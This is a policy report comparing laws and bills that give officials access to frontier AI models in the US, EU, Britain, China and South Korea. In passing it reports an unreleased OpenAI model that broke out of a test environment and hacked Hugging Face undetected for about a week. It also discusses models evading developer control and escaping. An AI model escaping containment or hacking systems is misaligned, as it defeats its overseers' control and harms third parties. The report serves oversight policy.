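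4. By when? The company must publish its report on a new model no later than the release. Summaries on internal use are due every three months, unless the company tells the state that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The incident deadlines run from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may never have to report.

5. How does the law protect secrets? A developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what it publishes, but must describe what it has removed and keep the full version for five years. California's public-records law does not apply to the reports that the state receives.

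6. What does refusal cost? A large developer can pay up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2 per cent, against a maximum of about 3 per cent under the EU AI Act for refusing access. Smaller developers have some duties under the Act but do not face its penalties.

7. Who reviews it? A court does, because the Attorney General has to sue before a company owes anything. The company can keep selling the model in the meantime, since the Act does not make release depend on compliance.

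## American bills that would require access

American officials have no clear legal power to test a model against its developer's wishes. Members of Congress proposed several ways to change this in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026. Two bills would give a federal agency access to the most powerful models before release. Other proposals would require developers to give private evaluators access, or would let officials shut down a dangerous model but not give them a right to examine it first.

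### Review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations under the bill in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment.

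The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The bill combines a power to demand access with control over release, which the European Commission has only in part. A company that refused the NSA access could not lawfully release its model, whereas one that refuses the Commission may be fined while it keeps selling. The bill might therefore work even without a large fine, and press accounts of it do not mention one.

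This pressure works only on a developer that wants to release its model, because a company that keeps a model for its own research has no launch to delay. The unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have escaped review.

Developers and the government could also disagree about how much access is required. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA would have "full access". A developer that had never built a helpful-only version might argue it had already given access to everything it had. Commerce could prevent this argument by listing the required versions and types of access in its regulations.

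### A model that is ready on 1 March

Suppose the bill is law and the regulations are in force. A developer finishes a covered model on 1 March and gives the NSA working access and all the required information that day, so the time limit runs from 1 March.

| Date | Position of the NSA's review | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The 30 days begin | Keep testing the model and prepare the launch |
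| 31 March | Finished, with no recommendations | Release the model |
| 31 March | Finished, with a recommendation to strengthen the filter on virology questions | Release on 14 April, if the work takes two weeks |
| 31 March | Extended by 30 days | Wait |
| 30 April | Extended review finished | Release, after carrying out any recommendations |
| 1 May | Still unfinished | Release without the NSA's conclusions |

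If the NSA neither finished nor extended the review by 31 March, the developer could release the model on 1 April.

The rule on modified models could disrupt this timetable. If the developer retrained the model to follow the NSA's advice, the new version might count as substantially modified and need its own review. A review that began on 14 April could last until 13 June. The regulations would need to exempt changes the NSA had requested, or give the agency a shorter period to check them.

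The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also gives them a reason to stall. A company that supplied a faulty interface for the first three weeks would leave the NSA nine days before it had to extend the deadline. Starting the review period only when the access works would reduce this problem. The NSA would still need enough staff to review several models at once, because a developer could release any model that the agency had not reached in time.

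Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so a full sixty-day review of either model would have lasted more than half the time between the releases. The delays would not accumulate, however, because a company can build its next model while officials examine the last one.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a compulsory AI testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and so already has scientists cleared to handle classified material.

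The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, a developer would have to provide the materials that the programme needs, which could include code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture. Nobody could deploy a covered model commercially without meeting these duties, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Judging by published accounts of the NSA bill, this bill would give officials a clearer right to see inside a model but less control over what the developer does after testing. To deploy a model, a developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asked for. A developer that did both could release a model that had performed badly in the tests, unless another law stopped it. Under the NSA bill, a bad result could lead to recommendations that the developer would generally have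 to follow.

### Audits by private evaluators

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would rely on private auditors instead. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework covering matters such as protecting model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.

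Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private body that checks whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would certify these organizations and that developers would have to give them "sufficient access". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes twice-yearly audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

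The draft would also put CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This is ten times its present budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards. The compulsory access would go to the verifiers, so CAISI's own testing would still depend on agreements.

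Obernolte and Trahan turned this work into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation, licensed verifiers would continually assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, which publishes unofficial summaries of bills, puts the revenue threshold for the largest developers at $5 billion and says that defying an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million or ten years in prison.

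Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, as Politico first reported on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its advanced models. The company could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

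The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

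These terms would have made Commerce's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much harder to issue. Officials would have needed to persuade a judge that a method for finding software flaws threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same would have been a strong defence. Court review protects companies from hasty or political orders, but it takes time that officials may not have if an agent is already loose. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary act without going to court first.

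### Shutdown without access

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to be able to slow or stop their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

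Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A company could owe up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules and up to $20 million for each day it ignored an emergency order.

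The bill would give officials no access to the model. They would learn of a danger mainly from the company's report and might have to decide on a shutdown without being able to check that report. The bill would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, and the bill's definitions exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because no law guarantees that companies can shut a system down.

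### Senator Cantwell's mixed system

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework in October. NIST would set standards for advanced models, government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. The framework would also cover open-source models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that it contains no legislative text and that its penalties are undecided.

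The table sets these proposals side by side. "None reported" means that published accounts of the proposal mention no such provision.

| Proposal | Who gets access | To what | Before or after release | Sanction | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Covered models, plus information on training, tests and deployment plans | Before, and again after substantial modification | Release generally waits for the NSA's recommendations | None reported |
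| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Energy Department | On request, material that can include code, data and weights | Before | Ban on deployment; at least $1 million a day | No general override |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers | What they need to check the safety framework | Twice a year, whatever the release date | Up to $1 million a day | Three-year bar on state laws specifically regulating model development |
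| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | What they need to assess the safety framework | Continuing | Emergency suspension by Commerce; penalties for defiance | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Incident reports only | After | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | None reported |
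| Cantwell framework | Government and private testers | Models under NIST's standards | Continuous | Undecided; civil or criminal | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | The company and its advanced models | Periodic | Halt ordered by a federal judge | Overrides certain laws, including California's |

### Officials or private evaluators

Gottheimer's main argument for government testing is that outside organisations can help developers but lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace official reviews. An evaluator who asks a model about nuclear or biological weapons has to know whether the answer is right, and the correct answer may be classified. Gottheimer told CBS News that the government "should be the one testing it" (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*).

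The argument is strong for weapons but weaker for other dangers, because an evaluator does not need state secrets to check whether an AI agent deceives its operators or breaks out of a test. A Democratic aide on Cantwell's committee suggested that national security specialists test for biological and nuclear weapons and that private groups test for deception and escape.

Supporters of private evaluators say these evaluators can adapt faster than government agencies. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods, instead of writing one testing method into law. An agency can also change its tests without new legislation, so this argument is strongest against statutes or regulations that specify tests in detail. Private evaluators would also be less exposed than an agency to orders from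 the White House, although the government would still decide who receives a licence.

The weakness of outside evaluators is that the company they examine pays them. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the outcome, but a developer that disliked one evaluator's report could hire a more lenient one the next time. Under Fathom's proposal, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. But a careless audit of a model's biological abilities may go unnoticed until somebody has misused the model. To find poor auditors earlier, officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves, which would also require access. A system of licensed evaluators therefore works better if the licensing agency has at least a limited power to require access.

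Private audits have one advantage before a model's release. An auditor who returns twice a year can ask how a company contains models still in development, while the NSA would see a model only when the developer was ready to release it. The June draft requires safety frameworks to address risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. A continuing audit would have had a better chance of finding the weakness before an escape like the one in July, provided the auditor looked at the test environment.

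Neither approach settles who has enough qualified people. Private groups would have to serve every large developer. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, monitor the size of the market. Officials would need a larger CAISI, new staff at the NSA, or both. Dividing the subjects between them seems the most practical use of scarce experts, but developers would have to answer to two sets of testers, and somebody would have to make sure that at least one set covered dangers such as hacking.

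### The case for keeping testing voluntary

The White House prefers voluntary agreements, as the framework in its June order shows. The best argument for this policy is that companies now give officials models without safeguards, and a legal duty could lead them to supply only what the law requires. Compulsory review would also delay useful products, including models that hospitals and utilities could use to find flaws in their own systems.

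Gottheimer accepts that responsible companies cooperated after Anthropic announced Mythos, but he said in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". His bill would limit the delay to 60 days for a developer that cooperates and gets no recommendations. A duty that applies to every developer would also remove a disadvantage of volunteering, since a company that now gives officials a month with its model may fall a month behind a competitor that does not.

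In a September letter to House leaders, ten members from both parties argued that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. This example supports outside monitoring and compulsory incident reports more directly than it supports testing before release. A government that had tested the finished model might have learned how well the model could hack, but not that the company's test environment was open to the internet.

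Some developers now want the law to require testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, which his company's draft would require. Republicans are divided over voluntary testing. Obernolte's bill would require the largest companies to accept verifiers, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

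### What the states would lose

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would give AI developers a single set of national rules in exchange for audits. Section 9(b) of the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A state therefore could not require developers to let its own auditors examine a model's weights. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set terms for their own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

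In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn today's state rules from a minimum into a federal maximum. The industry replies that differing state rules are expensive. CCIA, the technology trade group whose European branch opposed the Commission's powers, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what audits would cost a few large developers.

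On 19 November, Trahan changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new outline would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Courts might struggle to apply that test to laws on model access. If federal law required two audits a year without access to the model's weights, and a state required one audit with it, each law would be more protective in one respect. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring that the laws be compared duty by duty, or by letting a company satisfy both with one audit that met the stricter terms of each.

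Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Its October draft would override certain state laws, including California's. The two positions are consistent if the draft is strong enough to replace those laws. The draft's high threshold for halting a model and the need for a judge weaken it, but it would make outside evaluation compulsory, which California does not.

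### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majority at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will need a new number and new committee hearings.

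| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Introduced in the Senate; not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act as the sponsors' main bill on advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act | Before two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
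| AI Kill Switch Act | Before the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Cantwell framework | Principles only, with no bill text |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers; no sponsor announced |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the session ends, and he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which will make him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. The yearly defence bill is the usual way to pass measures that have run out of time, but the AI provisions that Lau and colleagues list as candidates for it concern chip exports, not access to models.

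Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These audits would have to examine models still in development. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, so her plan for joint government and private testing may have more influence there than the House bills.

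The Democrats' majorities are too small to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and could veto a bill that made testing compulsory. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including those of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A bill that relies on private evaluators is more likely to win Republican votes, since Obernolte and two other House Republicans have already sponsored one.

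## Comparable powers in Britain, China, South Korea and EU platform law

In January 2025, before the US Congress had decided whether to let officials examine AI models, the European Commission used a similar power under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to demand access to some of the interfaces of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can make an online service run a test while officials watch, but UK AISI has no legal right to test anything. Chinese officials test chatbots before companies may offer them to the public. South Korea's AI law lets officials enter a developer's offices, but the largest fine under it is about $20,000.

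### Inspecting a platform's algorithms

The DSA is a 2022 EU law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The Commission supervises the largest, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 93 of the text in the Council of the EU's register, the Commission gained its supervisory powers when the law entered into force, more than a year before most of the other rules applied.

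Article 69 lets the Commission inspect a company. Officials may enter premises, copy records, seal rooms, question staff, and require the company to give access to its IT system and algorithms and explain them, according to *Power to conduct inspections*, Prighter's online copy of the article. If the company resists, the member state must help, using the police where national law allows. A national judge who has to authorise this may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can review the lawfulness of the Commission's decision.

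Under Article 72, the Commission can demand access without visiting the company. It may order a platform to open its databases and algorithms, explain them and keep relevant documents, and it may appoint outside experts to help, according to Prighter's *Monitoring actions*. The power is meant for monitoring compliance, so the Commission does not need to suspect a breach first.

Article 72 of the Digital Services Act does not say whether officials may run an algorithm or only read it. This matters for recommender systems, which decide which posts a user sees, because their choices depend on code, on learned numbers like those in a language model, and on user data that changes by the minute. Someone with only the code could not reconstruct what a particular user saw on a past day. The power to make a company keep documents partly solves this problem. Article 92 of the AI Act does not expressly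 include such a power, so a developer could replace a model before evaluators reached it.

A company that refuses an inspection or disobeys an order under Article 72 of the DSA risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, a third of the AI Act's maximum for refusing access to a model. The Commission can also charge a company that refuses an inspection up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. At that rate, the payments would equal the maximum fine after 73 days. The DSA does not provide for daily payments when a company disobeys an Article 72 order, so the Commission can apply more financial pressure to enter a company's premises than to examine its algorithms remotely.

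### The demands on X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, according to EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under digital services act* (2025). Silicon Republic's *EU demands internal documents from X over DSA probe* reported that the case covered risk management, content moderation, misleading design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

Thirteen months later, on 17 January 2025, the Commission took three further steps, all concerning the recommender system. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* describes them:

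- X had to supply internal documents about the system and recent changes to it by 15 February, which gave it 29 days.
- X had to keep documents about future changes to its algorithms until 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner.
- X had to give officials access to some of its commercial APIs so that they could study content moderation and how accounts go viral.

Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was also examining the prominence X gave to certain accounts.

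The third demand was less intrusive than it sounds, because X sells API access to businesses, mainly so that they can collect posts and account data. Officials could use the API to measure how far different posts spread, much as an evaluator with black-box access sees a model's outputs. They could not see how the system had scored each post, so they depended on X's documents for that. They could also compare the two sources. For example, if the documents described a rule that treated all accounts alike but the data showed one account's posts spreading far more widely than those of similar accounts, officials could ask X to explain the difference.

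The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, nearly two years after opening the case. This was its first fine under the DSA, and it concerned the design of the blue checkmark, the register of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, before it made its demands about the recommender system, so the fine did not result from the new access.

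In January 2026, a year after demanding access, the Commission was still gathering evidence about X's recommender system. It widened that inquiry to include X's switch to a system based on Grok, the general-purpose AI model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. It also opened a new investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it. Earlier that month it had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

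X had meanwhile refused a more intrusive demand in France. In July 2025 it said that French prosecutors conducting a criminal investigation had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts for experts to analyse, and that it had a legal right to refuse. In February 2026 the prosecutors searched its Paris offices with Europol's help. Investigators can seize documents and computers in a search, but they are unlikely to obtain a working copy of a system that runs on servers elsewhere.

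The DSA could reach other AI developers through their products. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission can designate a service as very large at 45 million. If the Commission designated ChatGPT's search feature, Articles 69 and 72 would apply to it, but not to a model that OpenAI had not yet put into it.

### Britain's promised bill

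UK AISI tests models under the agreements described earlier, and no statute entitles it to access. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. It later told a Commons committee that it would shortly consult on binding rules and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim of the statutory footing was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the institute might have had no power to demand a model even if the government had kept this promise.

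The consultation did not follow as planned. In October 2025 a parliamentary committee heard that the consultation had reportedly slipped again and that the bill would cover future models rather than existing ones (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill. The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill instead, according to *AI*, an article by the charity Glitch that criticised the change.

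The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI law on 14 September 2026. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that UK AISI has no statutory power and that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor stop a release they consider too dangerous. British law applies mostly when somebody uses a system, so it places responsibility on a hospital or employer rather than on the developer. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none deals with it exclusively.

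The committee made 20 formal recommendations. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, sets out the main ones:

- a law that places heavier duties on riskier systems and models, with details in codes of practice;
- approval before release for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- a ban on very powerful systems that could cause widespread, serious harm, including by escaping human control;
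- a single independent regulator that can take systems off the market.

Requiring approval before release would strengthen the government's position most, because a regulator could withhold approval until its staff had tested the model. The committee did not draft the clauses, so Parliament would still have to decide whether "high risk to human rights" covers a general-purpose model whose main danger is that it could help somebody grow a virus.

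In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in British law. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

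The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training and delay or forbid a release. Keeping the two bodies apart would help the institute keep its access, since companies give it models without safeguards partly because it cannot punish them. But a regulator without its own testers would have to use the institute's findings, and developers would soon realise that what they showed the institute could reach the regulator.

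Jurisdiction is another difficulty, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The committee describes them as beyond Britain's reach, but this is only partly true. Parliament could apply a law to foreign companies that sell in Britain, as the EU does with its AI Act. A company with no British staff or assets could still ignore a fine, and it would have less to lose by leaving Britain than by leaving the larger EU market.

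Ministers have so far relied on persuasion. As AI minister, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) told Parliament that the government could not depend solely on companies to assess their own risks, and that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

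On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", because systems might soon build their successors without human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He also wants the G20 to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Such an agreement would help, but the institute would still need the developer's consent or a British law to get access to a model.

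### Ofcom and the chatbots

Ofcom has stronger powers over the online services it regulates. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it can send a company an information notice, a binding demand for any information Ofcom needs to carry out its duties under the Act. Ofcom can require the company to produce new information as well as hand over existing information. It can also require the company to let officials watch its systems remotely, including while the company runs a test that Ofcom has specified. Ofcom must give the company at least seven days' warning of a remote viewing.

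If Ofcom wanted to know whether a search engine's chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, it could choose 300 questions and order the company to put them to the chatbot while officials watched. This is more than an information power, because officials see the system working instead of relying on the company's report. But the company operates the system, so officials would need some way to confirm that it was running the version teenagers use. They also could not follow up a worrying answer with more questions unless the notice allowed it.

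The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Failing to comply can also be a crime, and Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who may be personally liable. Actual fines have been much smaller. In 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 plus daily penalties for not answering its requests. 4chan and another site had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The same year Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a website that used AI to make nude images of people, £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request.

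Ofcom opened its most important AI case so far on 12 January 2026, investigating whether X had protected British users from illegal sexual images made with Grok. The Act clearly covers X because users share posts there. Ofcom also pressed xAI for answers about the separate Grok service, but said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of how the Act treats chatbots. The Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with each other or publish pornography, but it may not cover those that only answer the person typing. Ministers said in February that they would close this gap.

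Information notices have therefore reached companies that offer AI products. The steps described here involved questions, documents and fines, and none gave British officials an xAI model to test. Ofcom's powers also depend on its duties to protect people online. It could ask how a service prevents users from finding instructions for making a weapon, but it would have no good reason to test a model that a developer had not released.

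### Tests before launch in China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 17 applies to public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. Companies offering these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

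The security assessment involves more scrutiny than the filing. Under rules from 2022, a company files an algorithm by supplying information such as its type, its purpose and a self-assessment report. For a chatbot built on a large model, officials also review the service before launch. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office with its safety report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The national office then reviews the application. A company that builds a product on another company's approved model can usually register through a simpler process. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the full process.

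In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical document listing 31 risks that the company has to measure, from content that undermines state power to discrimination and copyright infringement.

| Check | Minimum number of items | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data inspected by people | 4,000 | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
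| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Ordinary questions that it should answer | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

These tests are good at finding chatbots that often give forbidden answers, but much less good at finding rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 gave real help with a weapon, a random set of 1,000 questions would have less than a one-in-ten chance of producing such an answer. The model would pass even if it gave one, since the standard tolerates up to 100 unacceptable answers. The requirement in the last row of the table stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything connected with China or politics.

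Officials also test the models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC had required companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot to take part in a review in which officials put large numbers of questions to the models, many about politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company said that officials had worked from its conference room. The company failed the first time without learning clearly why, and the process took months. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal described agencies that help companies prepare for the test.

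These accounts come largely from unnamed staff, and the CAC publishes a list of approved services but not their scores. The accounts are nevertheless consistent with each other and with the published standard. They describe officials running the models, which is a form of model access, though the reported method resembles black-box testing with questions. It is not clear whether officials ever see a version without safeguards. They would not need one for their main purpose, which is to control what the public sees, but an evaluator looking for knowledge of biological weapons would want to know what the model could do if somebody removed the filters.

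Article 19 of China's 2023 generative AI measures requires companies to cooperate with official inspections after they launch a service. They must explain the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and provide "necessary" technical and data support. This support could include running the model for inspectors or giving them access to its internals. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential.

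The authorities can order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service, and can impose penalties under other laws. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fines under the Cybersecurity Law. Losing the right to operate is probably a larger threat than fines. The CAC said that, in a campaign against AI misuse between April and June 2025, it dealt with more than 3,500 products that broke the rules, including some that had not completed the required procedures.

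The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without passing the chatbot test. The European Commission's powers over a model before it is offered to the public are uncertain.

### A right of entry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations in training, the same as in California, and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how much harm it could do. When the Act took effect, officials said no Korean model had reached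 the threshold.

The minister can investigate under Article 40 after finding or suspecting a breach of certain duties, or after receiving a complaint. The ministry may then demand documents, and officials may enter a company's offices to examine its books, papers and other "materials or objects". This phrase might cover a file of model weights, as might the word "property" in the US Defense Production Act, but the Korean Act does not require a company to run the model for officials.

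If officials find a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The same maximum applies to companies that fail to tell users they are dealing with certain AI products, and to large foreign companies that fail to appoint a Korean representative when required. The Act does not list refusing an investigation among the acts that carry this fine, so a company could keep inspectors out without risking it unless the company then ignored a formal order.

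The ministry also announced that for at least the first year it would not impose fines and would investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or grave violations of people's rights. The first year was meant for advising companies, and an ordinary dispute over access to a model would have been unlikely to lead to an investigation.

Korean privacy law has already had more effect on an AI developer. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the recommendation of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The regulator analysed the public app's network traffic and DeepSeek's answers, and found that the app was sending users' data to a company linked to ByteDance. It did not need access to the model to find this out. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

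South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, as Britain once promised to do for its own institute. But the minister holds the power to investigate. An institute with a legal basis can still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, or on officials elsewhere in government, to get a model to test.

### The four regimes on the seven questions

| | EU platform law | Britain, Online Safety Act | China, 2023 measures | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
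|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | European Commission, with outside experts | Ofcom | CAC and other government bodies | Minister of Science and ICT |
| What triggers it? | Monitoring or investigating a very large platform or search engine | Any need connected with Ofcom's online safety duties | Launch of a public chatbot; later inspections | Suspected breach or complaint |
| What must the company hand over? | Documents, data, explanations, access to algorithms | Information, including new information; a view of tests | The service for testing, documents, technical support | Safety results, documents, access to offices |
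| By when? | The Commission sets a date; X had 29 days for documents | Ofcom sets a date; at least 7 days for remote viewing | Before launch; inspectors set later dates | Officials set a date, normally with 7 days' notice of an inspection |
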